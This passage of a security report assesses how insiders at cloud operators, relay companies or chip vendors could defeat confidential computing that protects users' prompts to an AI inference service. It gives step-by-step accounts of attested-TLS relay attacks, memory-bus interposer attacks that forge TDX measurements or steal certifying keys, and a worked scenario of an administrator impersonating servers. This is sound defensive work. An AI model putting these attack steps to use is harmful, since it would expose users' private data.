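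Given this record, an assessor should expect more flaws of the same kind. Choosing Intel may not avoid the problem. Schlüter and colleagues could not test TDX because Intel does not document how it checks memory routing. In a review they mention, Google Project Zero considered malicious UEFI on TDX and found no weakness, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

An attack on a flaw like this leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. Archived attestation reports would show which machines ran vulnerable firmware and when, but not whether anyone exploited the flaw. The altered UEFI and hypervisor are on the cloud operator's machines, where the attacker may be able to remove them.

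### Diverting the client's connection

An insider who controls only the network might try to send the client to the wrong machine. On the ordinary web, TLS (the protocol behind "https") prevents this with a certificate that ties a server's key to its name. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection, and some versions use the evidence in place of the certificate. Usama and Peg (2026) explained in a talk at the FOSDEM conference that without the certificate, nobody vouches for the server's identity, and that the measurement does not cover its hostname. The client therefore knows what software it has reached but not whose machine is running it.

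*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this in two protocols, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard. The attacker diverts the client to a different server, which can still present acceptable evidence. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that such a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the data centre's security chip should certify the machine's location. But physical access isn't the only danger, because a machine with a flaw like the one in Infinity Fabric would suit the attacker just as well, and it could be in the right data centre.

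In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from a genuine TEE but sends its data to the attacker. To prevent this, the protocol must bind the evidence to the connection, so that evidence from one connection is useless in another. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of how well current designs do this. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, examines seven bindings for evidence sent during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

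TLS derives several secrets in turn: a shared secret, then a key for the handshake messages, and finally a key for the application data, which would include the user's prompts. In a later revision of the draft, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) report how far each binding got:

| Evidence bound to | Products or designs using it | Last secret tied to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce (a random number used once) | Meta's Private Processing | None |
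| A separate attestation nonce | None listed | None |
| A value called the early exporter | None listed | Shared secret |
| The server's public key | None listed | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | A draft internet standard | Shared secret |

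None of the seven designs tied the evidence to the key that protects the prompts. The researchers' own proposal tied it only to the handshake key, and they think going further may be impossible if attestation takes place only during the handshake. Their results come from ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The results show that the designs permit relaying, but they don't demonstrate interception of a live service's traffic.

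#### What the attacker must already hold

The official record of the flaw is less alarming than some of the press coverage. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says that the attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key for the TLS connection. This requires physical access, a processor flaw, or a side channel. With the key, the attacker can impersonate the genuine service, and the client can't detect this from the attestation report.

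An insider who can extract the key can probably already read some prompts on that machine. Because of the weakness in TLS, they could also use the key to attract connections meant for well-protected servers, or to handle the traffic on a machine with no TEE. One badly protected machine is therefore a problem for the whole service.

An attacker may need less access when the evidence is bound only to a nonce. Sardar (2026), in slides for a July IETF meeting, shows the attacker passing the client's nonce to a genuine server and sending the resulting evidence back to the client. Because the evidence contains nothing about the server's key, the attacker appears to need control only of the network path. *TEE Anchor* also treats nonce-only designs as weak, and predicts that designs that include the server's certificate will resist relaying unless a key leaks.

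Meta's service is in the nonce-only row, though it is uncertain whether this applies to it. Sardar and colleagues list the service as vulnerable, citing Meta's technical white paper, but they do not report an attack on the running service, and another check in Meta's system might stop one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also links the CVE to Meta, whereas NVD's record names only Cocos AI.

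#### How the makers replied

Sardar's timeline begins with a private report to a vendor on 7 October 2025. The responses since then have varied:

- **Cocos AI** published an advisory in March 2026. NVD's record says that versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are affected, including a redesign in 0.7.0, and that no patch existed when the record appeared. An April entry in the change history at CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) puts the affected range below 0.9.0, which suggests that version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. The developers have also published their own account of the design and its limitations, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*.
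- **Privasys** acknowledged in July that the flaw applied to two of its software libraries.
- **The Confidential Computing Consortium's project** declared its code vulnerable in July and archived it five days later. The authors of the draft standard withdrew it the next day.
- **Edgeless Systems** published an advisory for Contrast on 29 July and rated the flaw 7.4 out of 10.
- **Meta** does not appear in the timeline, which ran to August 2026.

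Sardar and colleagues say they have ten more potential vulnerabilities under disclosure, with scores of up to 9.8 by their own preliminary estimates.

Vendors of competing designs accept the finding but dispute its scope. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault lies in the link between attestation and the network connection and leaves the hardware root of trust intact. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the point is fair. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, focus on protecting the key and recommend an SVSM, a small protected layer that runs inside the confidential VM beneath its operating system.

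Neither remedy replaces the other, because better protection makes the key harder to steal and a better binding limits what a thief can do with it. A designer could also run attestation after the handshake, which *TEE Anchor* says should prevent relaying, and keep an ordinary certificate check alongside it. In the example service, the client encrypts the prompt to a key that exists only inside the TEE. An attacker could not get that key by relaying a nonce, but one who stole it could still read the prompts.

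### Which attacks one person could carry out

The table gives the fewest people each attack would need if the software and hardware behaved as the sources describe.

| Attack | Powers needed | Fewest people | What the client sees | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve software that leaks prompts | Write a change and approve it | Two, or one if the reviewer misses it | Approved software | The change and its approver, in the code records |
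| Issue a false token at Google | Subvert Borg Prime and run an altered server | More than one; Google does not say how many | A server that can use the right key | Google's internal records |
| Issue a false token in the example service | Sign at the verifier and redirect traffic | Two, at different companies | A valid token | A token that contradicts the raw report, if anyone keeps both |
| Misconfigure Infinity Fabric on an unpatched machine | Install host firmware and control the hypervisor | One, if the same person can do both | A genuine signature on the approved measurement | An old firmware value in the report |
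| Exploit a flaw that needs only the hypervisor | Control the hypervisor | One | Probably a normal report | The cloud operator's logs |
| Relay a connection with a stolen key | Extract the key and redirect traffic | One, if the same person can do both | Valid evidence | Network logs, if anyone keeps them |

"One" here means a person who can act without a colleague's approval. If the cloud operator requires two people to change the hypervisor or sign host firmware, an attack through a hardware flaw needs two people again. Most customers can't see these rules, so they should ask the operator for them.

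The example service's independent verifier means that the false-token attack requires one more person, but it doesn't make a hardware flaw harder to exploit. One administrator at the cloud operator could use such a flaw to forge a report that deceives both the verifier and the model company, without help from anyone at either. The service should therefore refuse machines whose firmware is below the chip vendor's current minimum version, and the assessor should recalculate the threshold whenever the vendor publishes a new bulletin.

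## Judging attacks by people who can touch the machine

Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help against someone who can open the server. Technicians replace failed parts and contractors install new machines, so both can reach the memory modules that hold a confidential VM's encrypted data. An assessor has to decide whether such a person could read prompts without help from someone who controls the machine's software.

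### What the chip vendors exclude

Memory encryption is designed to stop some physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. The exclusion concerns devices placed on the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory, while the machine is running. The vendors word it differently:

- **Intel:** In its reply to two attacks of 2025, Intel says that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
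- **AMD:** AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".
- **NVIDIA:** The company told the journalist Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that physical controls and protections such as Intel TDX "reduce the risk to GPUs for this style of attack". Goodin reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

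NVIDIA's answer is weak because the research it was responding to had just broken TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD took the same position again in September 2026.

Customers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose public assurances on the subject were confusing, misleading or false. Intel says that anyone relying on a platform should understand its physical protection, which leaves customers to find out how well the cloud operator guards its machines.

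The weakness comes from a trade-off between security and scale. Server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. They also do not check that the memory returns the latest value. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, and its early desktop version used stronger encryption on only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers may need to protect a terabyte or more. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection at that size would significantly raise the cost of ownership. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel has indicated a microcode update cannot fix current chips, so the problem will probably last as long as the hardware.

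### Four attacks on the memory bus

Researchers have published four such attacks since September 2025. All use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail passively observe the memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

| Attack | Processors and memory | Cost of equipment | Host access also needed | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's reply |
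|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon; DDR4 | A student's budget | Probably the operating system, as with TEE.fail | SGX attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 | Under €50 | Probably the host's software | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; data protected by SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope, though newer Xeons have a mode that helps |
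| TEE.fail (2025) | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A modified operating system kernel | Intel's certifying key; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | $159 in parts | The hypervisor and BIOS | A TDX victim's memory; forged TDX measurements | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. One version fits in a briefcase. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, argues that excluding physical attacks made sense when they required million-dollar equipment but no longer does.

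#### Battering RAM and the limits of start-up checks

According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team, and Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. The new interposer evades checks made when the machine starts. According to the attack's website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it behaves normally at first and later, at the flip of a switch, redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Passing the start-up checks therefore does not rule out tampering with the memory.

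#### TEE.fail and the certifying key

TEE.fail matters most for remote attestation. Chuang and colleagues worked out the secret key of an Intel-signed program on a TDX machine by watching memory traffic while the program produced a single signature. This worked because the memory encryption is deterministic, which let them recognise which encrypted values the program was using. They needed a modified kernel because their device captures only part of the memory traffic, and the relevant data had to be in that part at the right time.

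TEE.fail recovered the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys. CENSUS had disagreed with Eisoldt and colleagues about whether that key is ever used on the machine itself. TEE.fail shows that it is, because the researchers could not have recovered the key from the memory bus if only Intel's systems used it. Intel still decides which keys to certify, but someone with physical access can steal one that it has certified.

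The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues describe recovering signing keys from encryption software inside an AMD confidential VM, which are different from AMD's own attestation key, although a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists attestation keys from both Intel and AMD as stolen. A stolen server key is still serious for an inference service because it could let an attacker impersonate the server, but it does not let the attacker certify any machine they choose.

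#### DDRop and forged measurements

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need to steal a key. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write, so the processor keeps using the old value, which still decrypts correctly. The interposer works with memory running at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes during one visit and do everything else in software.

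They used it against TDX in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** They switched on the victim VM's debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had an even chance of switching on the debug mode, and afterwards the victim's attestation status was unchanged.
- **Forging a measurement.** They started a VM of their own and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of an approved one. The processor then signed a valid report.

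The first DDRop attack works only in TDX's default mode. The optional cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel had recommended as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, prevents this attack but not the second. A service operator should still ask for that mode, but it would not stop someone from running altered server software that passes attestation.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers are releasing the board designs, firmware and attack code. Attackers will therefore need less expertise. SC Media describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

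### How one stolen key endangers other users

Each Intel server has its own key, so stealing one compromises only one processor's identity. But Keysight points out that a verifier cannot detect that a stolen key signed a report. Whoever holds the key can use it on any computer. Goodin notes that even a machine with another manufacturer's processor could then appear to have Intel's protection.

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Its reports were not tied to a particular confidential VM, so they could present a report from a different computer as their own. They ran a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection, and it still passed attestation.

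**Example – A server bought second-hand**

The example service runs on Intel processors. A network administrator at the cloud operator buys a used server of the same type and extracts its certifying key at home, away from colleagues and cameras. The administrator then signs a report that contains the approved measurement and their own public key, adds a GPU report from another machine, and diverts some of the service's clients to an unprotected computer.

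The verifier finds a certified key and an approved measurement, so it issues a token. The clients then encrypt their prompts to the administrator's key. Nobody has touched a machine in the data centre, and the users' data never reached the machine the certified key came from.

The damage can spread further if servers share secrets. Secret Network, a blockchain service, kept the same master key in every participating machine's TEE. Chuang and colleagues recovered it by attacking one machine, without using a stolen attestation key. An inference service whose servers share a decryption key would have the same weakness.

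Meta told Goodin that extra protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its WhatsApp servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD TEE. Customers should therefore ask their provider separately whether an attacker could impersonate its servers and whether an attacker could read memory on a genuine one.

### What revocation can repair

Intel or AMD can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject its attestation reports. But someone first has to notice that the chip's attestation key was stolen. A report forged with that key looks genuine, so the earliest clue might be the same chip appearing in two places, which only someone who keeps and compares reports would see.

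The vendor may also take time to act. *TEE Anchor* therefore proposes that the organisation running the machines issue its own certificates for them, which it can revoke without waiting for the vendor. In the prototype's tests, checking the organisation's revocation list added less than a millisecond.

A firmware update can also help, because attestation keys change with each security update and a verifier can require the latest version. But an attacker who still has access to the machine can extract the new key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. Updates may not help on AMD's EPYC Milan, because of the software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

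After revocation, an attacker still knows the prompts they have already read, and any secrets that genuine servers gave to the impostor stay exposed until the operator replaces them. In a talk on earlier SGX attacks, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised developers to assume that the TEE will break again and to plan for the next recovery. For an inference service, that plan should include replacing shared keys and deciding when to tell users.

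### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

If these attacks require physical access, it helps to know where the machine is. Ordinary attestation does not reveal this. Proof of Cloud is a general name for evidence that a confidential VM runs on a known operator's hardware. Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) is one way to produce it, developed by researchers at two universities and at Flashbots, which runs services for the Ethereum blockchain in TEEs.

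DCEA adds a second root of trust to the chip vendor's. This is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that the cloud operator has certified as part of its infrastructure. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes four steps, which are easiest to follow on a bare-metal server, where one customer rents the whole machine:

1. **Measure the host.** As the server starts, an Intel feature records hashes of its firmware, operating system and virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
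2. **Lock a key to that state.** The TPM creates a signing key that works only if the host started with the approved software. A certificate from the cloud operator links the key to its hardware.
3. **Link the VM to the key.** The confidential VM includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. **Check both together.** The verifier sends fresh challenges and receives the VM's report and a signed statement from the TPM. It checks both certificate chains, the hash of the key, and the start-up measurements that the two should have in common.

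This is meant to stop an attacker who runs the VM on a computer at home and forwards the TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud. In that case, the two pieces of evidence would show different keys or measurements. The verifier can also set a time limit, which makes forwarding over a long distance easier to detect.

On an ordinary rented VM, the cloud operator runs both the host software and the virtual TPM. *Proof of Cloud* acknowledges that the link then depends on the operator's integrity instead of on hardware alone, and calls the guarantee weaker. The example service rents confidential VMs, so it would get this weaker guarantee. Its choice of processor also matters, because the prototype uses Intel TDX, and SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements the design needs.

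#### What DCEA assumes about the cloud operator

DCEA treats the operator's software as hostile, and its threat model allows for insiders with administrator access to the host. But it trusts the operator to keep the hardware physically safe and to issue correct certificates. It argues that the operator would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack.

That argument may hold for a company, but it is much less convincing for a technician with debts or a grudge. DCEA rules out attackers who have a server in a basement, but not the people who work in the certified data centre. Flashbots acknowledges this and says it aims to make an existing trust relationship explicit. Users at least learn which company they are trusting.

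DCEA's security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, so it does not cover an attacker with a stolen Intel key. Such an attacker could put any hash in a forged report, and might try to combine it with TPM evidence from a genuine machine they had rented. A verifier should therefore also compare the chip's identifier with a list of machines that the operator vouches for.

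### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) uses two kinds of identifier. Every processor has a permanent registration number, and each server generates a resettable identifier when it first starts. Intel signs a document that links the two. The cloud operator keeps an inventory of its processors and signs an endorsement for each server's resettable identifier. The verifier checks that the identifier supplied with the attestation evidence matches one the operator has endorsed.

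This should stop the administrator with the second-hand server. *TEE Anchor*, which uses the same basic idea, explains that a stolen key does not help because the chip vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. A report forged with that key would carry the identifier of a chip that the cloud operator never endorsed.

POE is simpler to deploy than DCEA. Flashbots knew of no deployment timetable when it described POE, but *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel now ships it with its attestation software. POE supports only Intel's TEEs. *TEE Anchor*'s scheme also supports AMD's TEEs, and its check added about five milliseconds on TDX. On AMD, the verifier needs attestation reports that contain the chip identifier, and a service that uses AWS's operator-wide key may not get such reports.

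POE's identifier proves who owns the machine but doesn't cover the hypervisor, so POE won't detect an insider who alters the hypervisor on an endorsed server. DCEA's bare-metal version does measure the host software, and it might expose some of the changes that a memory-bus attack requires. The DCEA paper doesn't claim this, since its threat model excludes physical tampering.

The other limit is that operators must keep their records current. They should reset a server's identifier or revoke its endorsement when they sell or retire it. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps a valid identity until the endorsement expires or the operator revokes it. A dishonest operator could also hand over endorsed machines without resetting them. *TEE Anchor* likewise excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

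### Whether one technician is enough

In the example service, a technician who can only open the server probably cannot read prompts without help. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software, which the cloud operator's administrators have. Using a stolen key further requires the ability to direct clients to the impostor.

The following table assumes Intel processors in TDX's default mode.

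| Attack | Powers needed | Fewest people | Would a check of endorsed chips stop it? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a key from a privately owned server | Own a suitable server; redirect traffic | One | Yes | An unknown chip identifier in the report |
| Steal a key from one of the service's machines | Open the server; control the host; redirect traffic | Two: a technician and an administrator | No, until someone revokes the chip | Data-centre access records; perhaps one chip in two places |
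| Read a VM's memory with an interposer | Open the server; control the hypervisor and BIOS | Two: a technician and an administrator | No | The interposer, until someone removes it |
| Take home an endorsed server | Remove a server that nobody has reset; redirect traffic | Two: a technician and an administrator | No, until someone revokes the endorsement | A gap in the inventory |

Without a check of endorsed chips, the collusion threshold is one. The insider who redirects traffic doesn't need to be a technician and could work for either the cloud operator or the relay company. With the check, these attacks need two people, but both may work for the same cloud operator, perhaps on the same shift. As with hardware flaws, the independent verifier does not raise the threshold.

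The attack requires two insiders only if the operator keeps physical access separate from system administration. One is enough if an administrator has a badge for the server room, or if the person who installs a server also loads its BIOS and hypervisor. De Meulemeester and colleagues list contractors with access to server racks among the possible attackers, along with anyone who can plant an interposer during delivery or set-up. An assessor should ask who handles a machine before it enters service, whether technicians work in pairs, and whether anyone inspects the memory slots after a repair.

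Separating staff roles offers no protection if the operator itself carries out the attack. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own TEEs.

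## Judging attacks from inside the chip vendor

A technician has to open a server to steal its attestation key, but some of the chip vendor's employees may be able to create or copy such a key without visiting a data centre. Others can change the firmware or the chip itself. An assessor should consider five powers separately, because different teams probably hold them and an attacker with only one would still need something else, which differs for each power.

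| Power | Who probably holds it | What else the attacker needs | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that is in no genuine chip | Staff who run the certificate service | A way to send clients to a false server | An unknown chip identifier, if the verifier has a list |
| Keep secrets from manufacture | Staff who generate or store the chips' keys | A way to send clients to a false server | Perhaps one chip in two places |
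| Sign harmful firmware or microcode | Firmware developers and release staff | Someone to install it on the target machine | The signed file, if anyone keeps a copy |
| Alter the design | Chip designers, manufacturers and their suppliers | Access to the machine, or a way to get data out of it | A flaw that looks like a mistake |
| Answer falsely from a vendor-run verifier | Staff who run the verifier or publish its data | An altered or vulnerable server that clients will reach | A signed answer that contradicts other evidence |

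The second column is an inference from the work involved. AMD's public specifications for its attestation certificates do not list any teams or the number of people who must approve a signature.

### Certifying a false key

AMD issues certificates through its Key Distribution System. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the system as hardware security modules (HSMs), which use secret keys without revealing them, and the equipment around them. Each product line has a root key that certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the attestation keys of individual chips. An insider who could make the intermediate key sign a public key of their choice could pass off any computer as a protected server. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, so a stolen signing key could stay useful for a long time.

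Outsiders would struggle to spot the extra certificate. AMD's system generates each chip's certificate on request, keeps no copy and gives every one the serial number zero. The public interface returns a certificate to anyone who supplies the chip's identifier, but it has no command for listing them all. The shared serial number may also make the extra certificate harder to revoke, because standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number. AMD does not explain how it would revoke one chip's certificate while leaving the others valid.

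Intel certifies servers through a registration service. The server sends a record of its processors, including secret platform keys that the processors have jointly established and encrypted for Intel. According to Intel, the service checks each processor against a database of hardware key certificates, derives the public half of the server's certifying key from the platform keys, and issues a certificate. Intel's patent *Platform attestation and registration for servers* describes a key generation facility that supplies the device certificates, although a patent does not show what a company built. If the live service works this way, someone who could add a fake processor to the database might get a fake server certified without access to the signing key.

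NVIDIA's root certificate is used to verify the GPU's reports, so the assessor should also ask NVIDIA where it keeps the matching private key, who can use it and how many people must agree to its use. The assessor should enter "unknown" until NVIDIA answers.

### Copying the secrets of a genuine chip

If an insider forges a report for an invented chip, checking its identifier against the chips the cloud operator has endorsed would catch it. Copying the secret from a chip already in the operator's racks is more dangerous because the forged report then carries an endorsed identifier.

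Intel fuses two secrets into each processor and keeps a copy of one, the Root Provisioning Key. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that, according to older documentation, the copy is stored in an HSM in a protected data centre, but that Intel no longer documents this key. Intel says it generates the second secret, the Root Seal Key, at random and deletes all traces of it from its systems after burning it into the chip. Nobody outside Intel can verify the deletion, so customers have to trust that it happened.

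On servers that use the registration service, the deletion matters less than it appears to. The certifying key is derived from the platform keys, which the server sends to Intel. A service that can derive the public half of the certifying key from them can presumably derive the private half too. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for cloud operators, says that Intel stores the encrypted platform keys under direct registration, while under indirect registration the operator stores the record and includes it when requesting a certificate.

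Customers can see which method the operator chose, because a certificate from direct registration has an attribute called CachedKeys set to "true". A verifier could refuse such certificates. This would stop an insider from retrieving stored keys years later, but not one who copies the keys while the service is processing a request.

AMD publishes less about its chips' secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that AMD has no public documentation of how the processor protects its root seed, the secret from which all of the chip's attestation keys derive. The way AMD issues certificates suggests that it also keeps a copy of the seed, or something equivalent. An attestation key depends on four firmware version numbers, and AMD's specification says that customers may request a certificate for any permitted values, including versions AMD has not released. On EPYC Milan, this allows more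 than 500 million combinations per chip, although the same specification also says that the service rejects numbers above the latest version, which would reduce the total. AMD is unlikely to have stored so many public keys for every chip. More probably, its system derives them from a stored secret, in which case it could derive the private keys too.

The operator-wide key that AWS uses concentrates the risk further. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes one 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud operator and product line. Anyone who stole one seed could impersonate any of that operator's machines in that product line, and a list of endorsed chips would not stop them. AWS's customers should therefore ask who has access to its seeds.

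Three published cases give an idea of what a chip's secrets are worth, though all three involve flaws that outsiders, not insiders, exploited or claimed to have exploited.

- **2019:** On AMD's first generation of protected processors, an attacker could install old firmware, extract the chip's key and sign reports for any firmware version. As *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) explains, a successful attestation is what persuades a customer to send secrets such as a disk encryption key. The key was fixed, so AMD could not repair the damage with an update.
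- **2024:** A researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said that he had extracted an Intel Root Provisioning Key. Intel (2024) replied that he had physical access to an older machine without current protections, that the key was still encrypted, and that it would apply only to that machine. It said that TDX was not affected.
- **2026:** When the researchers behind *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported that they could extract EPYC Milan's root seed, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed.

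AMD's reply is unsatisfactory for anyone still renting those machines. The earlier flaw, which AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details, is in code that nobody can change after manufacture. Requiring a minimum firmware version cannot stop someone who has the seed, so the example service should not accept any Milan processors.

### Signing harmful firmware or microcode

AMD signs both the firmware on its security processor and its microcode, the lower-level code that controls how the main processor carries out instructions. An AMD employee who could get a harmful version of either signed could defeat the isolation.

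Such an employee still has to get the code onto the right machine. They could slip it into an ordinary release, which would reach many customers without the cloud operator's help but would also give outside researchers copies to study. Or they could pass a signed file to an administrator at the cloud operator, who could install it on one machine. AMD allows operators to load new firmware from the motherboard's storage or, for some components, while the machine is running.

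*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that customers cannot rebuild the chip vendor's lowest layers of code and must trust the vendor for them. It argues that the operator cannot use these layers to target one victim, because they are identical for every user of the hardware. That is true of an operator acting alone, who can install only what the vendor has signed. The second route weakens this reassurance, because an operator's administrator with an accomplice at the vendor could install a special version on a single machine.

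A client probably could not tell a harmful firmware release from the honest one if both had the current version number. AMD derives attestation keys from the firmware's version numbers, not its content, so both releases would lead to the same key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* suggests including a hash of the firmware in the derivation. But AMD could then no longer publish several releases under one version number, and newer firmware could no longer attest as an older version.

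In 2025, researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in the cryptography that AMD processors use to check microcode updates. It let attackers load their own microcode and, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, "completely subvert the microcode root of trust". AMD issued updates with higher version numbers, which verifiers can require. Although exploiting EntrySign required no one at AMD, it is still the best evidence of what an AMD employee with signing power could do, because that employee could do the same without the flaw. Requiring the newest version would not stop the employee, who could give a harmful update the newest number.

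The attack on Milan shows that someone who can sign the chip's firmware can also obtain its attestation keys. In one version, the researchers substituted their own public key for the one the chip uses to check firmware. They could then sign firmware with the highest possible version number, 255, and such firmware receives a seed equivalent to the root seed. Someone with AMD's real signing key could skip the substitution and collect the seed of any Milan machine that loaded their firmware.

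Publishing source code helps outsiders find mistakes. AMD released part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and the researcher Tom Dohrmann later found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. But outsiders cannot rule out an addition made just before signing unless they can also rebuild the code and match it to the signed file.

### Altering the design

A change to the chip's design would be the hardest to detect and the slowest to carry out. The insider would have to act long before the target's prompts existed, and the change would usually affect every chip of that model. They would also need a way to exploit it later. For example, a hidden weakness in memory encryption is useful only to someone who can run software on the host or perhaps in a neighbouring VM. The VM's user would not have to work for the cloud operator, since anyone can rent a VM.

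Outsiders who found an insider's change might not recognise it as deliberate. On Milan, AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed but not from writing to them, and an attacker could use this to recover the seed one bit at a time. AMD had designed error checks that would have made this harder, but they were switched off. The researchers could not tell whether AMD had left out the write protection or had built it and left it disabled by default. Nothing suggests that anyone at AMD did this on purpose, but a deliberate weakness could look the same, and the person responsible could plausibly call it an oversight.

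### Answering falsely from the vendor's verifier

When Intel launched SGX, it checked reports for customers through the Intel Attestation Service. It later added tools that let others check them. Today anyone can verify a TDX report, but the verifier still needs data from Intel, including the list of current firmware versions, the identity of the program that signs reports, and the lists of revoked certificates.

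An Intel insider could therefore mislead an independent verifier without controlling it, by supplying data that wrongly describes a vulnerable version as current. Every verifier that used the data would accept unpatched machines, and an administrator at the cloud operator could then exploit the flaw. Using a separate verifier company, as the example service does, would not prevent this.

This attack is easier to detect than a false certificate, though someone has to check for it. Intel requires production services to keep local copies of the data and refresh them at least every 30 days, so customers and verifiers already hold copies they could archive and compare. A false list sent to only one verifier would differ from everyone else's, and one sent to everybody would contradict Intel's own security bulletins.

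If a vendor-run service such as NVIDIA's checks the GPU's report and the verifier keeps only the result, nobody can later show that the result was wrong. The verifier should keep the raw report as well.

### Whether the operator and the vendor have to collude

People who defend confidential computing often say that the cloud operator and the chip vendor would have to collude to break it. Trask and colleagues make this argument, and they are careful not to call the technology "trustless". The argument rests on two premises:

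1. A forged certificate does not give the chip vendor access to users' traffic.
2. Access to users' traffic does not give the cloud operator a valid certificate.

**Example – A false server with no visitors**

An employee of the example service's CPU vendor could certify a false key and use it to sign reports from an unprotected computer at home. The verifier would accept those reports.

The employee receives no prompts, because clients still connect to the model company's real servers and encrypt to keys that the employee does not have. To get prompts, the employee needs an accomplice who can redirect clients. A cloud administrator could do this, and someone at the relay company or the model company might be able to as well.

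The first premise holds in this example, but the usual conclusion is too narrow because the accomplice does not have to work for the cloud operator. Speaking of companies colluding is also misleading, since the attack needs only an employee with the right power on each side. Trask and colleagues ask users to judge whether the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer have enough incentive to collude, but users can't learn much from a company's incentives about whether two of its employees could be bribed or threatened.

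The second premise depends on the hardware working as designed, and the hardware has repeatedly failed to do so. The Infinity Fabric flaw, the Milan attack and TEE.fail each let an attacker obtain a valid report or a certified key without an accomplice at the chip vendor. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on which flaws are currently unpatched, so an assessor who relies on it should date the conclusion.

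Even with perfect hardware, the argument gives no protection between companies if one company plays both parts:

| Service | Designs the hardware that provides the protection | Runs the machines | Separate companies that would have to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example service | Two chip vendors | A cloud operator | Two |
| Google's Private AI Compute, for inference on TPUs | Google | Google | None |
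| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Amazon | None |
| Apple's original Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple | None |

"None" means that the company could break the promise without outside help. It does not mean that one employee could.

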